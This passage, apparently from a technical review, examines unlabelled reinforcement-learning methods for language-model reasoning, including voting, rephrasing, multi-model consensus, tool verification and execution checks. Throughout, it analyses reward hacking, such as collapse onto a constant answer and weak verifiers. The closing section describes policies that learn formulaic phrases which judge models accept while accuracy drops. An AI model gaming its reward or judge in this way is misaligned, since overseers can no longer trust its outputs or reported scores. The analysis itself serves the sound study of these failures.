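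*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score differently, as a training weight. Three small models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last response becomes the reference. Each earlier model then trains on its own response, with more weight the less that response helps predict the reference. Average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of mathematics problems. The weighting is odd because training on a response makes it more likely, so the responses that fit the reference worst are reinforced most. The method does not penalise giving the same answer to different questions.

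### Rewording the question

A model might give a wrong answer because of some accident of wording. Co-rewarding-I, the variant of Co-rewarding that uses rephrased questions instead of a slow teacher, tries to remove such errors:

1. Before training, another model rewrites every question without changing its meaning.
2. The policy samples a group of rollouts for the original question and another for the rewritten one.
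3. The majority answer to the rewritten question becomes the label for the original, and the reverse.
4. The algorithm computes advantages within each group and updates the policy on both.

Suppose the policy answers the original question with 12 in five of eight rollouts and with 7, the correct answer, in two. On the rewritten question, it answers 7 five times and 12 twice. Each version's majority answer becomes the label for the other, so the update rewards 7 on the original and 12 on the rewritten version. In each group, the two rewarded rollouts get an advantage of +1.73 and the other six get −0.58. The update therefore moves the model towards the correct answer for one wording and towards the wrong answer for the other. Since both wordings mean the same thing, these effects should largely cancel, so cross-labelling does more to slow the reinforcement of wrong answers than to correct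 them.

The safeguard has no effect when different wordings of a question produce the same mistake. A model that wrongly counts 0 as a positive integer will probably do so however the question is phrased. A model that answers 1 to every question also answers 1 to the rewritten versions, so it keeps the full reward.

Other teams have since used Co-rewarding-I as a baseline, with mixed results. In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained three models on about 14,000 DAPO problems that Qwen3-32B had rewritten, and averaged accuracy over eight benchmarks. *Beyond Majority Voting* compares Co-rewarding-I with TTRL on two other models, averaging results over four mathematics benchmarks.

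| Model and comparison | Before training (%) | Ordinary voting (%) | Rephrased questions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct (Du and colleagues) | 27.3 | 27.8 | 30.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base (Du and colleagues) | 40.0 | 46.4 | 46.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base (Du and colleagues) | 44.9 | 50.2 | 50.2 |
| Qwen3-1.7B (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | 33.9 | 41.9 | 39.9 |
| Qwen3-8B (*Beyond Majority Voting*) | 47.6 | 58.2 | 52.5 |

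Rephrasing gave a clear improvement only on Llama, and it did worse than ordinary voting in both comparisons in *Beyond Majority Voting*. Wang and colleagues tested an early version of the method on 30 combinations of models and benchmarks, and it did worse than ordinary voting in 23 and better in two. In all of these comparisons, researchers developing a competing method ran rephrasing as a baseline, and they may have tuned it less carefully than their own method.

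Rewriting can also change a question's answer, which makes both labels wrong even when the model solves both versions. Du and colleagues criticise Self-Harmony, another method based on rephrasing, for frequent and potentially catastrophic changes in meaning. TTVS faces the same risk because it also trains on variants of each question. Comparing variants can't expose a constant answer in TTVS either.

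### Several models voting together

Yuan, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Wisdom of the Crowd*, use different models instead of different wordings. Their method, RLCCF (reinforcement learning from coevolutionary collective feedback), works as follows:

1. Each of $N$ models samples $K$ responses to the question.
2. For each model, the algorithm calculates self-consistency, $SC_n$, which is the majority share among that model's own responses.
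3. Each response counts as $SC_n$ votes for its answer, and the answer with the highest total becomes the label for all the models.
4. Each model earns 1 for every response that matches the label and updates its own weights with GRPO.

The paper justifies the weights by the strong correlation between self-consistency and accuracy on MATH-500, with coefficients between 0.89 and 0.99 for the four models. The correlation may not last, since training raises self-consistency whether or not the answers are right.

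The weights also reduce the protection that using several models should offer. Suppose one model has collapsed and answers 1 in all 16 responses, while three healthy models each give the correct answer in 9 of 16. The correct answer would win an unweighted vote by 27 to 16. With the weights, the collapsed model has 16 votes and the others have 3 × 9 × 9/16, or about 15.2, so the collapsed model would set the label for all four.

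Yuan and colleagues trained their models together on 700 problems, 100 from each of the seven subjects in the MATH training set. The table shows average percent accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | TTRL | RLCCF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9 | 40.3 | 40.6 |
| GLM-4-9B | 33.0 | 37.0 | 38.5 |
| InternLM3-8B-Instruct | 34.5 | 39.7 | 39.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.7 | 24.0 | 25.5 |
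| Majority vote of all four | 48.7 | 48.1 | 50.9 |

Most of the improvement also appears with ordinary voting. RLCCF adds 1.5 points for two of the models and almost nothing for the other two. In the last row, RLCCF raised the accuracy of the joint vote by about 2 points, while training each model separately slightly lowered it. Sharpening alone can't explain this gain, so the models seem to have learned something that carried over between questions.

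The trial provides little evidence about collapse, because ordinary voting did not collapse on any of the four models. Training with self-certainty did reduce the Llama model's average accuracy to 2.2%, even at its best checkpoint.

*Co-RL* (2026) removes a model's own votes from its label. It arranges the models in a ring and rewards each one for matching the majority answer of the model before it. A model can't change its own label directly, but its answers still influence the next model and, through the rest of the ring, eventually affect its own label. If every model answers 1, every model earns the full reward.

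### Errors that voters share

Yuan and colleagues' theoretical argument represents each model's answer as the truth plus a bias, and assumes that the biases are independent and average to zero. With enough models, the average answer then approaches the truth. They consider independence reasonable because the models come from different developers and have different architectures and training data. (The argument also treats voting as averaging. The average of 2 and 12 is 7, but 7 can't win a vote if no model gives it.)

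If each bias has variance $\sigma^2$ and any two have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average bias is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{N}\right)$$

Four models reduce the variance to 25% of its original value when $\rho = 0$, but only to 62.5% when $\rho = 0.5$. With $\rho = 0.5$, no number of models can bring it below 50%.

Studies of many models show that their errors are far from independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compares 71 models on one collection of benchmark results and 349 on another, and measures how often two models give the same wrong answer to questions that both get wrong. Two related Llama models did so 97% of the time, and a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.9% of the time, although they have no publicly known connection. More accurate models also had more highly correlated errors, so replacing weak voters with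 strong ones may not make the votes more independent.

*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examines 160 questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark that all 37 models it tested got wrong. Each question has nine wrong options. If the models had guessed at random among these, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On seven questions, at least 36 of the 37 models chose the same wrong option.

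The effect on voting is clearest in a test of legal knowledge, *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). Models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of them.

These are mostly multiple-choice tests, where a few tempting options make shared errors more likely. Errors on competition problems with numerical answers probably overlap less. But the overlap still matters for training, because a joint vote gives the wrong label with the most confidence when several models make the same mistake. RLCCF could also increase the overlap over time, since it trains every model to match the same labels.

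Answers to rewordings of a question have even more in common than answers from different models, because the same model produces them all. Rewording a question can reveal sensitivity to phrasing, and adding a second model can reveal gaps in one developer's training data, but neither is likely to reveal a misconception that is common in the text all the models were trained on.

### Second votes and weighted votes

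Du and colleagues try to get a second opinion from the same model by briefly making it less sure of itself. Their method, dual consensus reinforcement learning (DCRL), repeats these steps:

1. Sample 16 rollouts from the policy, here called the anchor, and record each answer's share, $p_0(a)$.
2. Copy the policy and take one gradient step on the copy with the loss $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability of each token the anchor wrote. This makes confident tokens less likely and turns the copy into the "explorer".
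3. Sample 16 rollouts from the explorer and record the shares, $p_1(a)$.
4. Choose the label with the highest harmonic mean, $2p_0p_1/(p_0+p_1)$.
5. Give a reward of 1 to rollouts that match the label, 0.5 to those that match the anchor's majority answer if it is different, and 0 to the rest.
6. Update the original policy and discard the explorer. The explorer's rollouts enter the update only if the anchor's majority share has averaged more than one half over recent steps.

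The harmonic mean is low if either share is low, so an answer needs support from both sets of rollouts. In the following example, the anchor's most common answer narrowly loses.

| Answer | Anchor's share | Explorer's share | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (wrong) | 10/16 | 3/16 | 0.288 |
| 7 (correct) | 4/16 | 6/16 | 0.300 |

If the explorer had answered 12 once more, 12 would have scored 0.357 and won. The method therefore works only if the gradient step weakens wrong answers more than correct ones. Du and colleagues' proof that DCRL chooses better labels than ordinary voting assumes this selective effect, though a confident correct answer should lose probability in the same way as a confident wrong one.

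A collapsed model is even harder to change. To avoid numerical errors, DCRL caps each token's probability just below 1 before computing the loss. In a standard implementation, tokens above the cap have no gradient, so the step would leave the model's most certain tokens unchanged. A policy that gives the answer 1 with near certainty would win both votes and earn the full reward.

With training on the 14,000 DAPO problems, DCRL's average score over eight benchmarks beat ordinary voting's by 3.6 points on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, 1.0 on Qwen3-4B-Base and 0.7 on Qwen3-8B-Base. DCRL nearly matched training with an answer key on the first two models but was 2.6 points behind on the third. When models trained directly on the test questions, DCRL's average advantage over TTRL ranged from 1.1 to 3.3 points across four models.

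The second vote seems to contribute little. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the average over five benchmarks was 56.3% for the full method and 56.0% when the anchor's ordinary majority vote supplied the label. Including the explorer's rollouts in every update, instead of only when agreement was high, reduced the average to 53.4%. Du and colleagues acknowledge that the method reinforces errors when both votes share a strong bias.

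SCOPE, the method in *Beyond Majority Voting*, gives more weight to confident responses. It measures how concentrated the model's predictions are at each token, then averages this within each reasoning step and across the steps in a response. In the paper's illustration, answer B has three of eight votes and the correct answer, D, has two, so D can win only if its responses are on average more than 1.5 times as confident as B's. The weighting helps when a correct minority is more confident than a wrong majority, and does harm when a wrong minority is more confident than a correct majority.

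SCOPE also divides the rollouts into subgroups and gives each subgroup its own label, based on a random resample of all the responses. When two answers are nearly tied, some subgroups get one as their label and some get the other, so a small lead doesn't immediately decide which answer is rewarded. The algorithm chooses the subgroup size by balancing how many rollouts match their labels against how many different labels appear. If all the rollouts answer 1, every resample contains only 1s, and every subgroup gets the label 1.

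SCOPE's gains are larger than DCRL's. Its average score on four mathematics benchmarks was higher than ordinary voting's by 4.4 points on Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 2.1 on Qwen3-1.7B, 1.8 on Llama3.1-8B-Instruct and 4.0 on Qwen3-8B. Only one of the 16 individual results was lower than ordinary voting's, by 1.3 points for Llama on MATH-500.

Other methods try to discount unreliable votes. Yang and colleagues, whose voting run on AIME 2024 levelled off early, propose to refine the model's distribution of confidence scores during training and use the refined distribution to improve the labels. RESTRAIN makes the model penalise itself to limit the effect of spurious votes. Du and colleagues left RESTRAIN out of their comparison because its developers had not released the code.

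Wang and colleagues have a narrower aim, which is to limit the damage from votes decided by an unlucky sample. Their method, PC-Dr.DPO (prompt-conditional distributionally robust DPO), pairs responses that gave the chosen answer with responses that didn't. Within each question, it weights a pair in proportion to

$$\nu^{1/\beta_x}, \qquad \beta_x = \beta_{\text{base}}\,\kappa(x)$$

Here $\nu$ is the probability that the current policy, judged against the previous one, already ranks the pair in the desired order, and $\kappa(x)$ is the majority share. A weak majority makes $\beta_x$ small, which concentrates the weight on pairs that need little change. For example, if two pairs have $\nu$ equal to 0.8 and 0.5, lowering $\beta_x$ from 1 to 0.25 reduces the second pair's share of the weight from 38% to 13%. The average remaining error, which limits the size of the update, falls from 0.32 to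 0.24.

This makes training more cautious when the vote is divided, but not when the model is confidently wrong. A second mechanism stores the responses the first time the vote on a question is unanimous. If a later vote disagrees with the stored answer, the algorithm trains on the stored responses instead. This keeps the model from forgetting correct answers, but also from correcting wrong ones. On MATH-500 with a Llama model, removing the store reduced accuracy from 58.4% to 56.3%.

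### Rewards for steady reasoning and for variety

Zhang and colleagues, who proved that voting converges on the policy's favourite answer, designed CoVo to look at how a response reaches its answer. They found that in correct responses, the model tends to favour the final answer early and stay with it, while incorrect ones wander more. CoVo turns this into a reward:

1. Sample several responses and list their different final answers.
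2. Divide each response into $T$ steps. At each step, measure how probable the model would find each listed answer if it had to answer at that point.
3. Calculate consistency, the fraction of steps at which the response's own final answer is the most probable one.
4. Calculate volatility, the position of the last step at which some other answer was more probable, divided by $T$.
5. Combine the two for all responses with the same final answer, and give them a shared reward.

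As an example, two responses each have five steps, numbered 0 to 4. The first favours its own answer at steps 2, 3 and 4, so its consistency is 0.6 and its volatility is 0.2. The second favours its own answer at steps 0, 2 and 4, so its consistency and volatility are both 0.6. Subtracting volatility from consistency would give a reward of 0.4 for the first response and 0 for the second.

Zhang and colleagues consider subtraction too sensitive to outliers and use vectors instead. Each response becomes a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle is its volatility in radians, and the reward is the length of the average vector. Because a vector's length doesn't depend on its angle, a lone response earns 0.6 in both examples, and a group of equally volatile responses earns as much as a steady group with the same consistency. Volatility matters only when it varies among responses with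 the same answer. This contradicts the paper's claim that the vector reward responds to volatility in the same way as subtraction.

If all the responses give the same answer, no other answer can be more probable, so consistency is 1, the highest possible value, at every step. Zhang and colleagues set such questions aside because unanimous answers provide little learning signal, but doing so doesn't train a collapsed model to change its answers.

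CoVo also includes a curiosity bonus for improbable text, meant to preserve variety. By the formula in the paper, a model with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens would get a bonus of about +11.9 for completely random text and −2.6 for text it is certain of, while the consistency part of the reward is at most 1. Unless the implementation scales the bonus down, random text followed by a constant answer would receive a much higher reward than a clear correct solution. Qwen2.5-Math-7B already produced similar output under ordinary voting.

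Zhang and colleagues found no such failure when they trained three instruction-tuned models of 3 to 7 billion parameters on unlabelled questions from the Open-Reasoner-Zero collection. On the two 3-billion-parameter models, CoVo matched or beat TTRL on all seven benchmarks, but usually by less than half a point. Its largest lead, 2.5 points on AMC 2023, is one problem out of 40. CoVo also beat training with an answer key on some benchmarks, by similarly small margins. With only one response scored per question, these differences are too small to show that the reasoning reward adds much to the vote.

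EVOL-RL encourages variety more directly, by combining the majority vote with a reward for reasoning that differs in meaning from that of the other responses. In *Beyond Majority Voting*'s comparison on Qwen3-8B, it averaged 58.2%, the same as TTRL, but did better on AIME 2025 and worse on AIME 2024. The added reward doesn't require the answers to vary, so a model could write a different argument each time and still always answer 1.

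### Constant answers, shared errors and length of trial

For each reward, the table shows whether a constant answer can earn the maximum score for agreement and whether an error shared by the voters can win. The last column shows whether the trials reached a point at which ordinary voting collapsed, the minimum needed to test a safeguard against collapse.

| Method | Can a constant answer earn full marks? | Can a shared wrong answer win? | Did the trials outlast ordinary voting? |
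|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-question subtraction | No | Yes | No known trial |
| Co-rewarding-I | Yes | Yes, if it survives rewording | In one of Wang and colleagues' settings |
| RLCCF | Yes, if all the models give it | Yes | No, voting did not collapse |
| DCRL | Yes | Yes, if it survives the gradient step | No, voting did not collapse in about 220 updates |
| SCOPE | Yes | Yes, especially if confident | No, voting did not collapse |
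| PC-Dr.DPO | Yes, in that unanimity brings no penalty | Yes | In one of three settings |
| CoVo | Yes | Yes, if the reasoning is steady | No, voting did not collapse |
| EVOL-RL | Yes, if the reasoning varies | Yes | No, voting did not collapse |

Most of these trials show that a method improves accuracy over a period in which ordinary voting also works, so they are not evidence that the method prevents collapse.

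Wang and colleagues' trial is the most informative because they reported the final checkpoint of every run rather than the best one, and marked the runs that collapsed. They tested five instruction-tuned models on six benchmarks, training on the test questions each time. They report that PC-Dr.DPO matched or beat the strongest baseline in 24 of 30 settings. By their table, those 24 include 18 wins, four ties and two settings in which every method collapsed. PC-Dr.DPO lost in the other six.

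Ordinary voting collapsed in three settings, and PC-Dr.DPO collapsed in two of them. In the third, PC-Dr.DPO raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, trained on 1,351 mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, from 43.5% to 45.8%. Co-rewarding-I also avoided collapse there, but ended at 35.8%, below the untrained model. On the same questions, ordinary voting reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct from 39.5% to 10.9%, while PC-Dr.DPO raised it to 45.3%. This is the best evidence that any method in this group protects against serious damage, though it comes from one benchmark.

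The two shared collapses were on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where both models started with accuracy below 1%. They are an exception to the finding by He and colleagues that training stayed stable on small question sets, even on one chosen because its majority answers were wrong. The wrong answers in that set had strong support, whereas a model that solves almost nothing on AIME probably gives such scattered answers that the most common one keeps changing. The more cautious updates of PC-Dr.DPO evidently weren't enough to prevent the collapses.

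The AIME scores also suggest widespread lock-in. Wang and colleagues averaged each score over 32 responses to each of 30 problems, so a score could take nearly a thousand different values. Excluding collapsed runs, PC-Dr.DPO has eight scores on AIME 2024 and 2025, and seven of them are whole multiples of one thirtieth, such as 3.3%, 13.3% and 20.0%. Most likely, the trained models answered each problem either correctly every time or incorrectly every time. The trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, would have solved the same six AIME 2024 problems every time and never solved the other 24.

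## Evidence on rewards checked from outside the model

The rewards in the previous two sections all come from answers that language models produced. An outside check relies on something the policy can't influence, such as an answer key, a Python interpreter or a proof checker. If the policy answers 1 to every question, it earns the reward only where 1 is correct, however consistent its answers are.

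### Which errors a reward can survive

Training on majority votes can work about as well as training on correct answers for a while, even though the votes are often wrong. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson and Huang, 2026) compares the updates that the two rewards produce. On five models, the majority-vote update agreed with the answer-key update as closely as two independent answer-key updates agreed with each other. Wilson and Huang attribute this to voting errors on different prompts pushing the weights in unrelated directions and cancelling out over a large batch. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the correct labels also preserved the update's direction, but flipping the same share by a shared rule destroyed it.

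A simple calculation, not taken from the paper, shows why the two kinds of error differ. Suppose each reward $r$ has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of flipping between 0 and 1. Its expected value is then

$$\varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,r$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.3$, a correct response earns 0.7 on average and a wrong one 0.3. The gap shrinks from 1 to 0.4, but training still favours correct responses. If the errors follow a rule instead, for example if the checker accepts every response that contains a certain phrase, the policy can earn the reward on every problem by learning to include that phrase.

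Constant-answer collapse is an extreme case of a shared error, so Wilson and Huang's result fits both the early success of voting and its later failure. The result describes only single updates, however, and they found that training with the answer key still ended with more accurate majority votes on held-out questions. How often an outside checker errs probably matters less than whether the checker always misjudges some kind of response.

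### A few correct answers among many unlabelled questions

A full answer key gives the most reliable reward signal but costs the most to produce. One compromise is to use correct answers on some questions and majority votes on the rest.

With even a small labelled set, a constant answer no longer earns the maximum reward. Suppose a quarter of the questions have labels, and 1 is the correct answer to 2% of those. A policy that always answers 1 earns 0.25 × 0.02 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.755 on average. A policy that gives one consistent answer per question, and is right on 60% of them, earns 0.90. With labels on only 1% of the questions, the averages are 0.990 and 0.996, so the advantage nearly disappears.

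The labels also have to take effect before the collapse is complete. If every rollout already answers 1, all eight rollouts in a group get zero reward on a labelled question whose answer is 7, so there is no reward gradient. On the unlabelled questions, rollouts that all give the same wrong answer still get full reward.

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *TraPO*, tested this compromise on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and found that simply mixing the two kinds of question was of little use. Their method instead selects which unlabelled questions to trust:

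1. During a warm-up period, update the policy only on labelled questions, but sample answers to all of them.
2. In each pass over the data, record every question's pass rate. For a labelled question, this is the share of correct answers. For an unlabelled one, it is the majority share.
3. Compare the sequence of pass rates for each unlabelled question with the average sequence for the labelled ones, using cosine similarity.
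4. After the warm-up, also train on the unlabelled questions with the most similar sequences, with the majority answer as the label.

The table shows average accuracy in percent on six mathematics benchmarks and on three benchmarks from other fields.

| Training questions | Mathematics | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| None | 19.0 | 15.4 |
| 45,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 38.2 | 52.4 |
| 1,000 labelled | 39.4 | 52.1 |
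| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, majority vote | 39.2 | 50.2 |
| 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 42.6 | 56.1 |
| 4,000 labelled | 43.1 | 56.7 |
| 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled, TraPO | 45.6 | 59.7 |
| 45,000 labelled | 45.5 | 57.3 |

Adding majority-vote rewards on 3,000 questions to training on 1,000 questions with correct answers slightly lowered both averages, while TraPO's selection raised the mathematics average by 3.2 points. In the paper's results table, TraPO with 4,000 labels scores lower than training on all 45,000 on AIME 2024 and AMC, ties on a third benchmark, and has practically the same mathematics average. The abstract, however, states that TraPO with 4,000 labels is better on every benchmark.

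Training on 1,000 labelled questions alone did slightly better in mathematics than training on majority votes for 45,000 questions. Training on 4,000 labelled questions alone produced 24.1 of the 26.5 points that the full answer key added. Some of that gain is probably the easy kind discussed earlier, such as learning the answer format, but the returns to labelling fall quickly on this model.

It is less clear why the selection works. Cosine similarity ignores the overall level of the pass rates, and the majority share also rises on a question where the model is locking in a wrong answer. If the labelled average goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6 and such a question goes from 0.4 to 0.6 to 0.8, their similarity is 0.99, while a question that stays at 0.5 throughout scores 0.93. The measure could therefore rank lock-in above no change. In practice it seems to have done better, since the team reports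 that accuracy was over 40% higher on the most similar tenth of the unlabelled questions than on the least similar tenth.

The labels gave less protection when the unlabelled questions came from other fields. Training on 1,000 labelled mathematics questions and 1,000 unlabelled questions from other fields gave an average mathematics score of 35.2% with ordinary voting on the unlabelled questions and 41.0% with TraPO. In the main experiment, 1,000 labelled questions alone gave 39.4%. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, unsupervised training collapsed within tens of steps, while TraPO kept improving.

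A developer can also choose which questions to label. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) compares several ways of choosing them on DAPO, using correct answers for 20% of the questions and majority votes for the rest. One method selects questions by the entropy of the model's answers. If this means labelling the questions with the most divided answers, it would skip questions the model confidently gets wrong, where a majority vote does the most harm.

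### Votes weighted by running code

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* introduces T3RL, a method that needs no known correct answers. T3RL keeps the majority vote but gives more weight to answers that a calculation confirms. A second language model, the verifier, turns each rollout's reasoning into a short Python program. If the program's output matches the rollout's final answer, the rollout counts as five votes instead of one.

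In the earlier example with eight rollouts, 12 had three votes and the correct answer, 7, had one. If the program confirms only the 7, the correct answer wins five votes to three. If it also confirms one of the 12s, the wrong answer wins seven to five. That can easily happen, because the program follows the rollout's own reasoning. Running it would expose an arithmetic error, but if the rollout misread the question, a program that faithfully follows that reading would reproduce the wrong answer and confirm it.

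The researchers trained five Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 4 billion parameters on the test questions of AIME 2024, AMC and MATH-500. T3RL scored higher than TTRL in all 15 comparisons, usually by 1 to 4 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the paper breaks this gain down by type of verifier.

| Verifier | Accuracy on AIME 2024 (%) |
|---|---|
| None (ordinary majority vote) | 15.8 |
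| The policy itself, with code | 16.7 |
| Separate 1.5B coding model, without running code | 18.3 |
| Separate 1.5B coding model, with code | 20.8 |
| Separate 7B coding model, without running code | 20.0 |
| Separate 7B coding model, with code | 21.7 |

With the smaller coding model, half of the 5-point gain came from the second model's judgments and half from running the code. However, 5 points is only one and a half problems out of 30, and the ordinary voting scores for this model are Zuo and colleagues' published results, not new runs. The smaller coding model was a poor verifier of its own work, but Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B did almost as well as the separate model.

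The verifier was also unreliable. Its verdicts were right 73% to 75% of the time, but rejecting every rollout would have been more accurate, since most were wrong. It accepted 41% to 59% of the correct rollouts, and fewer than 40% of the rollouts it accepted were correct. The extra votes can still help if the verifier accepts correct rollouts more often than wrong ones. This explains why moderate weights worked better than counting only confirmed rollouts. With a 0.5-billion-parameter verifier, the labels became less stable than under ordinary voting.

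T3RL doesn't remove the incentive for a constant answer. The weights only determine which of the policy's answers wins the vote, so if all the rollouts answer 1, they all get the full reward even when no program confirms it. Ordinary voting didn't collapse in the mathematics runs, so we can't tell from them whether the weights would delay collapse.

A separate trial used logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie. In one puzzle, A says that B is a knave, and B says that they are of different types. The verifier translates the puzzle into logical constraints, and the Z3 solver finds that A must be a knave and B a knight. Ordinary voting lowered a small Qwen model's accuracy from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%. This is a much stronger result, but once the translation is right, the solver finds the answer by itself, so the check is close to an automatically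 generated answer key.

### Execution, numerical tests and proof checkers

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a majority vote or an answer key. He et al. call this a generation-verification asymmetry and give several examples. LADDER, a system for learning integration, checks a proposed antiderivative by evaluating it numerically at sampled points. In formal mathematics, a model writes its proof in a language such as Lean, and a program checks every step.

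Both kinds of check depend on how people set them up. For example, $\sin(x^2)$ is an antiderivative of $2x\cos(x^2)$. Adding $\sin^2(\pi x)$ makes the answer wrong, but the derivative of the added term, $\pi\sin(2\pi x)$, is zero at every whole number. A test that compared derivatives only at whole numbers would accept the wrong answer, while one that used random points would almost certainly reject it. A proof checker has no such gaps, but it only confirms that the proof establishes the formal statement. AlphaProof trained on millions of automatically formalised problems, and if a problem is translated wrongly, a valid proof can solve a different problem from the one intended.

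Running code accurately shows what a program does, but it isn't always an outside check on whether the program is correct. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) runs a group of candidate programs on generated inputs for which nobody knows the right outputs. A vote decides which output counts as correct for each input, and a program's score is the fraction of inputs on which it matches the most common output. Suppose six of eight programs share a bug that affects two of ten inputs. Those six score 1.0 and the two correct programs score 0.8. If none of the inputs triggers the bug, all eight score 1.0. The paper acknowledges both problems.

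### Absolute Zero

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, get correct labels from execution without any human questions or answers. One model writes programming tasks and solves them. Each task has a program $p$, an input $i$ and the output $o$ that Python returns when it runs $p$ on $i$. The solver sees part of this and has to supply the rest:

- **Deduction.** Given the program and the input, predict the output.
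- **Abduction.** Given the program and the output, find an input that produces it. Any input that works is correct, because several may give the same output.
- **Induction.** Given half of a set of input-output pairs and a short description, write a program that also produces the correct outputs for the hidden half.

The model chooses the program but can't choose what the program returns, so answering 1 to every deduction task succeeds only when the output is 1.

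It could try to write programs that always return 1, so the reward for writing tasks discourages this. If $\bar r$ is the solver's average success rate on a task, the task earns

$$r_{\text{propose}} = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \bar r = 0 \text{ or } \bar r = 1 \\ 1 - \bar r & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

A task that the solver always gets right earns no reward. Zhao and colleagues say that tasks of moderate difficulty earn the most, but by this formula a task solved once in eight attempts earns 0.875 and one solved four times earns 0.5. The reward is therefore highest for the hardest tasks that the solver still sometimes solves. Unlike a vote, the interpreter gives every task a definite correct answer, at least if the program is deterministic.

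The check for determinism is weak. The system runs each program twice and keeps it if the outputs match, so a program that returns a different result one time in ten would pass 82% of the time. Such programs would add some wrong labels, but they would do much damage only if the proposer wrote many of them.

Training raised Qwen2.5-7B-Coder's average on three coding benchmarks from 56.6% to 61.6%, and its average on six mathematics benchmarks from 23.9% to 39.1%. The mean of the two final averages, 50.4%, was 1.8 points above that of the best comparable model trained on human-written questions. That model used 57,000 mathematics questions and started from a different version of Qwen2.5-7B, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward.

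The improvement in mathematics is surprising because none of the tasks were mathematics problems. It also calls for some caution, since Qwen models can gain a lot on these benchmarks from almost any reward. On Llama-3.1-8B, the combined average rose only from 16.0% to 19.2%, and a model trained on human-written mathematics questions reached 20.5%. Absolute Zero shows that training can work without human labels when a program determines the right answer, but it gives little guidance for fields where no program can do that.

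### A model that checks its own arithmetic

He et al. tested a less resource-intensive check, in which the model judges its own answers. They used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, 3, 7 and 25 can make 46 as 3 × 7 + 25. There are 192 ways to arrange three numbers, two operations and the brackets, and 7,680 ways for four numbers, but checking a proposed expression takes only a few arithmetic steps.

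Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base were trained on 4,000 puzzles. After writing a solution, the model was asked in a second prompt whether the expression was correct. Both models reached higher accuracy on 1,000 separate puzzles than with a reward based on the response's average log-probability.

The paper's wording leaves some doubt about which score served as the reward in the self-verification run. It says that the model evaluates its own solutions, but also that a ground-truth scoring function computes the reward score. The reward must have been the model's own verdict, with the scoring function used for measurement and for the comparison run with true rewards. If the scoring function had supplied the reward in both runs, they would have been the same, and reward accuracy would have been 1 throughout. Instead, accuracy in the self-verification run fell at around step 200, then recovered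 and settled above 0.5. The paper also calls the self-verification reward a proxy used during training.

He and colleagues interpret the dip as the policy trying to exploit the verifier, and the recovery as a sign that it was learning to solve the puzzles. Reward accuracy above 0.5 is weak evidence for this. A verifier that accepts everything has a reward accuracy equal to the share of correct solutions, and Qwen3-1.7B-Base ended with an accuracy below 60%. A verifier that had come to accept nearly every expression could therefore have produced the curve. The continued rise in the true success rate is better evidence, because a verifier that accepted everything would have provided no gradient.

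The result also depended on the wording of the second prompt. The base model learned with only one of the two wordings tested, a detailed one that told it to check the expression step by step and not to look for a new expression. The instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B learned with both, and rose from above 60% to over 80%.

He and colleagues present self-verification as an example of external rewards, and argue that such rewards rest on procedures that don't degrade as the model improves. That is true of a program that evaluates the expression, but in this experiment the model did the arithmetic in text, so its verdict depended on its weights and could change with every update. The reward was therefore intrinsic. A short program could have checked Countdown answers perfectly, so the task is convenient for studying self-verification but gives little reason to use it.

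### Judges that accept empty arguments

Longer training on a different task ended badly. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with a method called RLME. A judge model receives the question, the full response and the prompt "Is the answer correct?" The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the judge assigns to "Yes". In the main experiment, the policy model was also the judge.

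At first, the judge's reward worked as well as an answer key. Accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90% under both rewards, with nearly the same curve over six trials. When Rentschler and Roberts trained for much longer, accuracy fell sharply while the reward kept rising. The responses had become formulaic, repeating the final answer many times or asserting that it was "the only logical conclusion", and the judge accepted them.

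The same empty sentence works on every question, so this is the kind of shared error that ruins an update. It also doesn't depend on the judge changing along with the policy. In a shorter experiment with frozen judges from other model families, accuracy also peaked and then began to decline under two of them, SmolLM3 and Gemma 3.

Using a panel of judges didn't solve the problem. The researchers averaged the log-probabilities from the policy itself and three frozen models (Llama-3.2-3B, SmolLM3-3B and Mistral-Nemo). Averaging logarithms gives each judge something close to a veto, since a response that three judges rate at 99% and the fourth at 1% gets a lower reward than one that all four rate at 50%. The reward was smoother than with one judge, but accuracy collapsed in the same way because the policy found phrases that most of the judges accepted.

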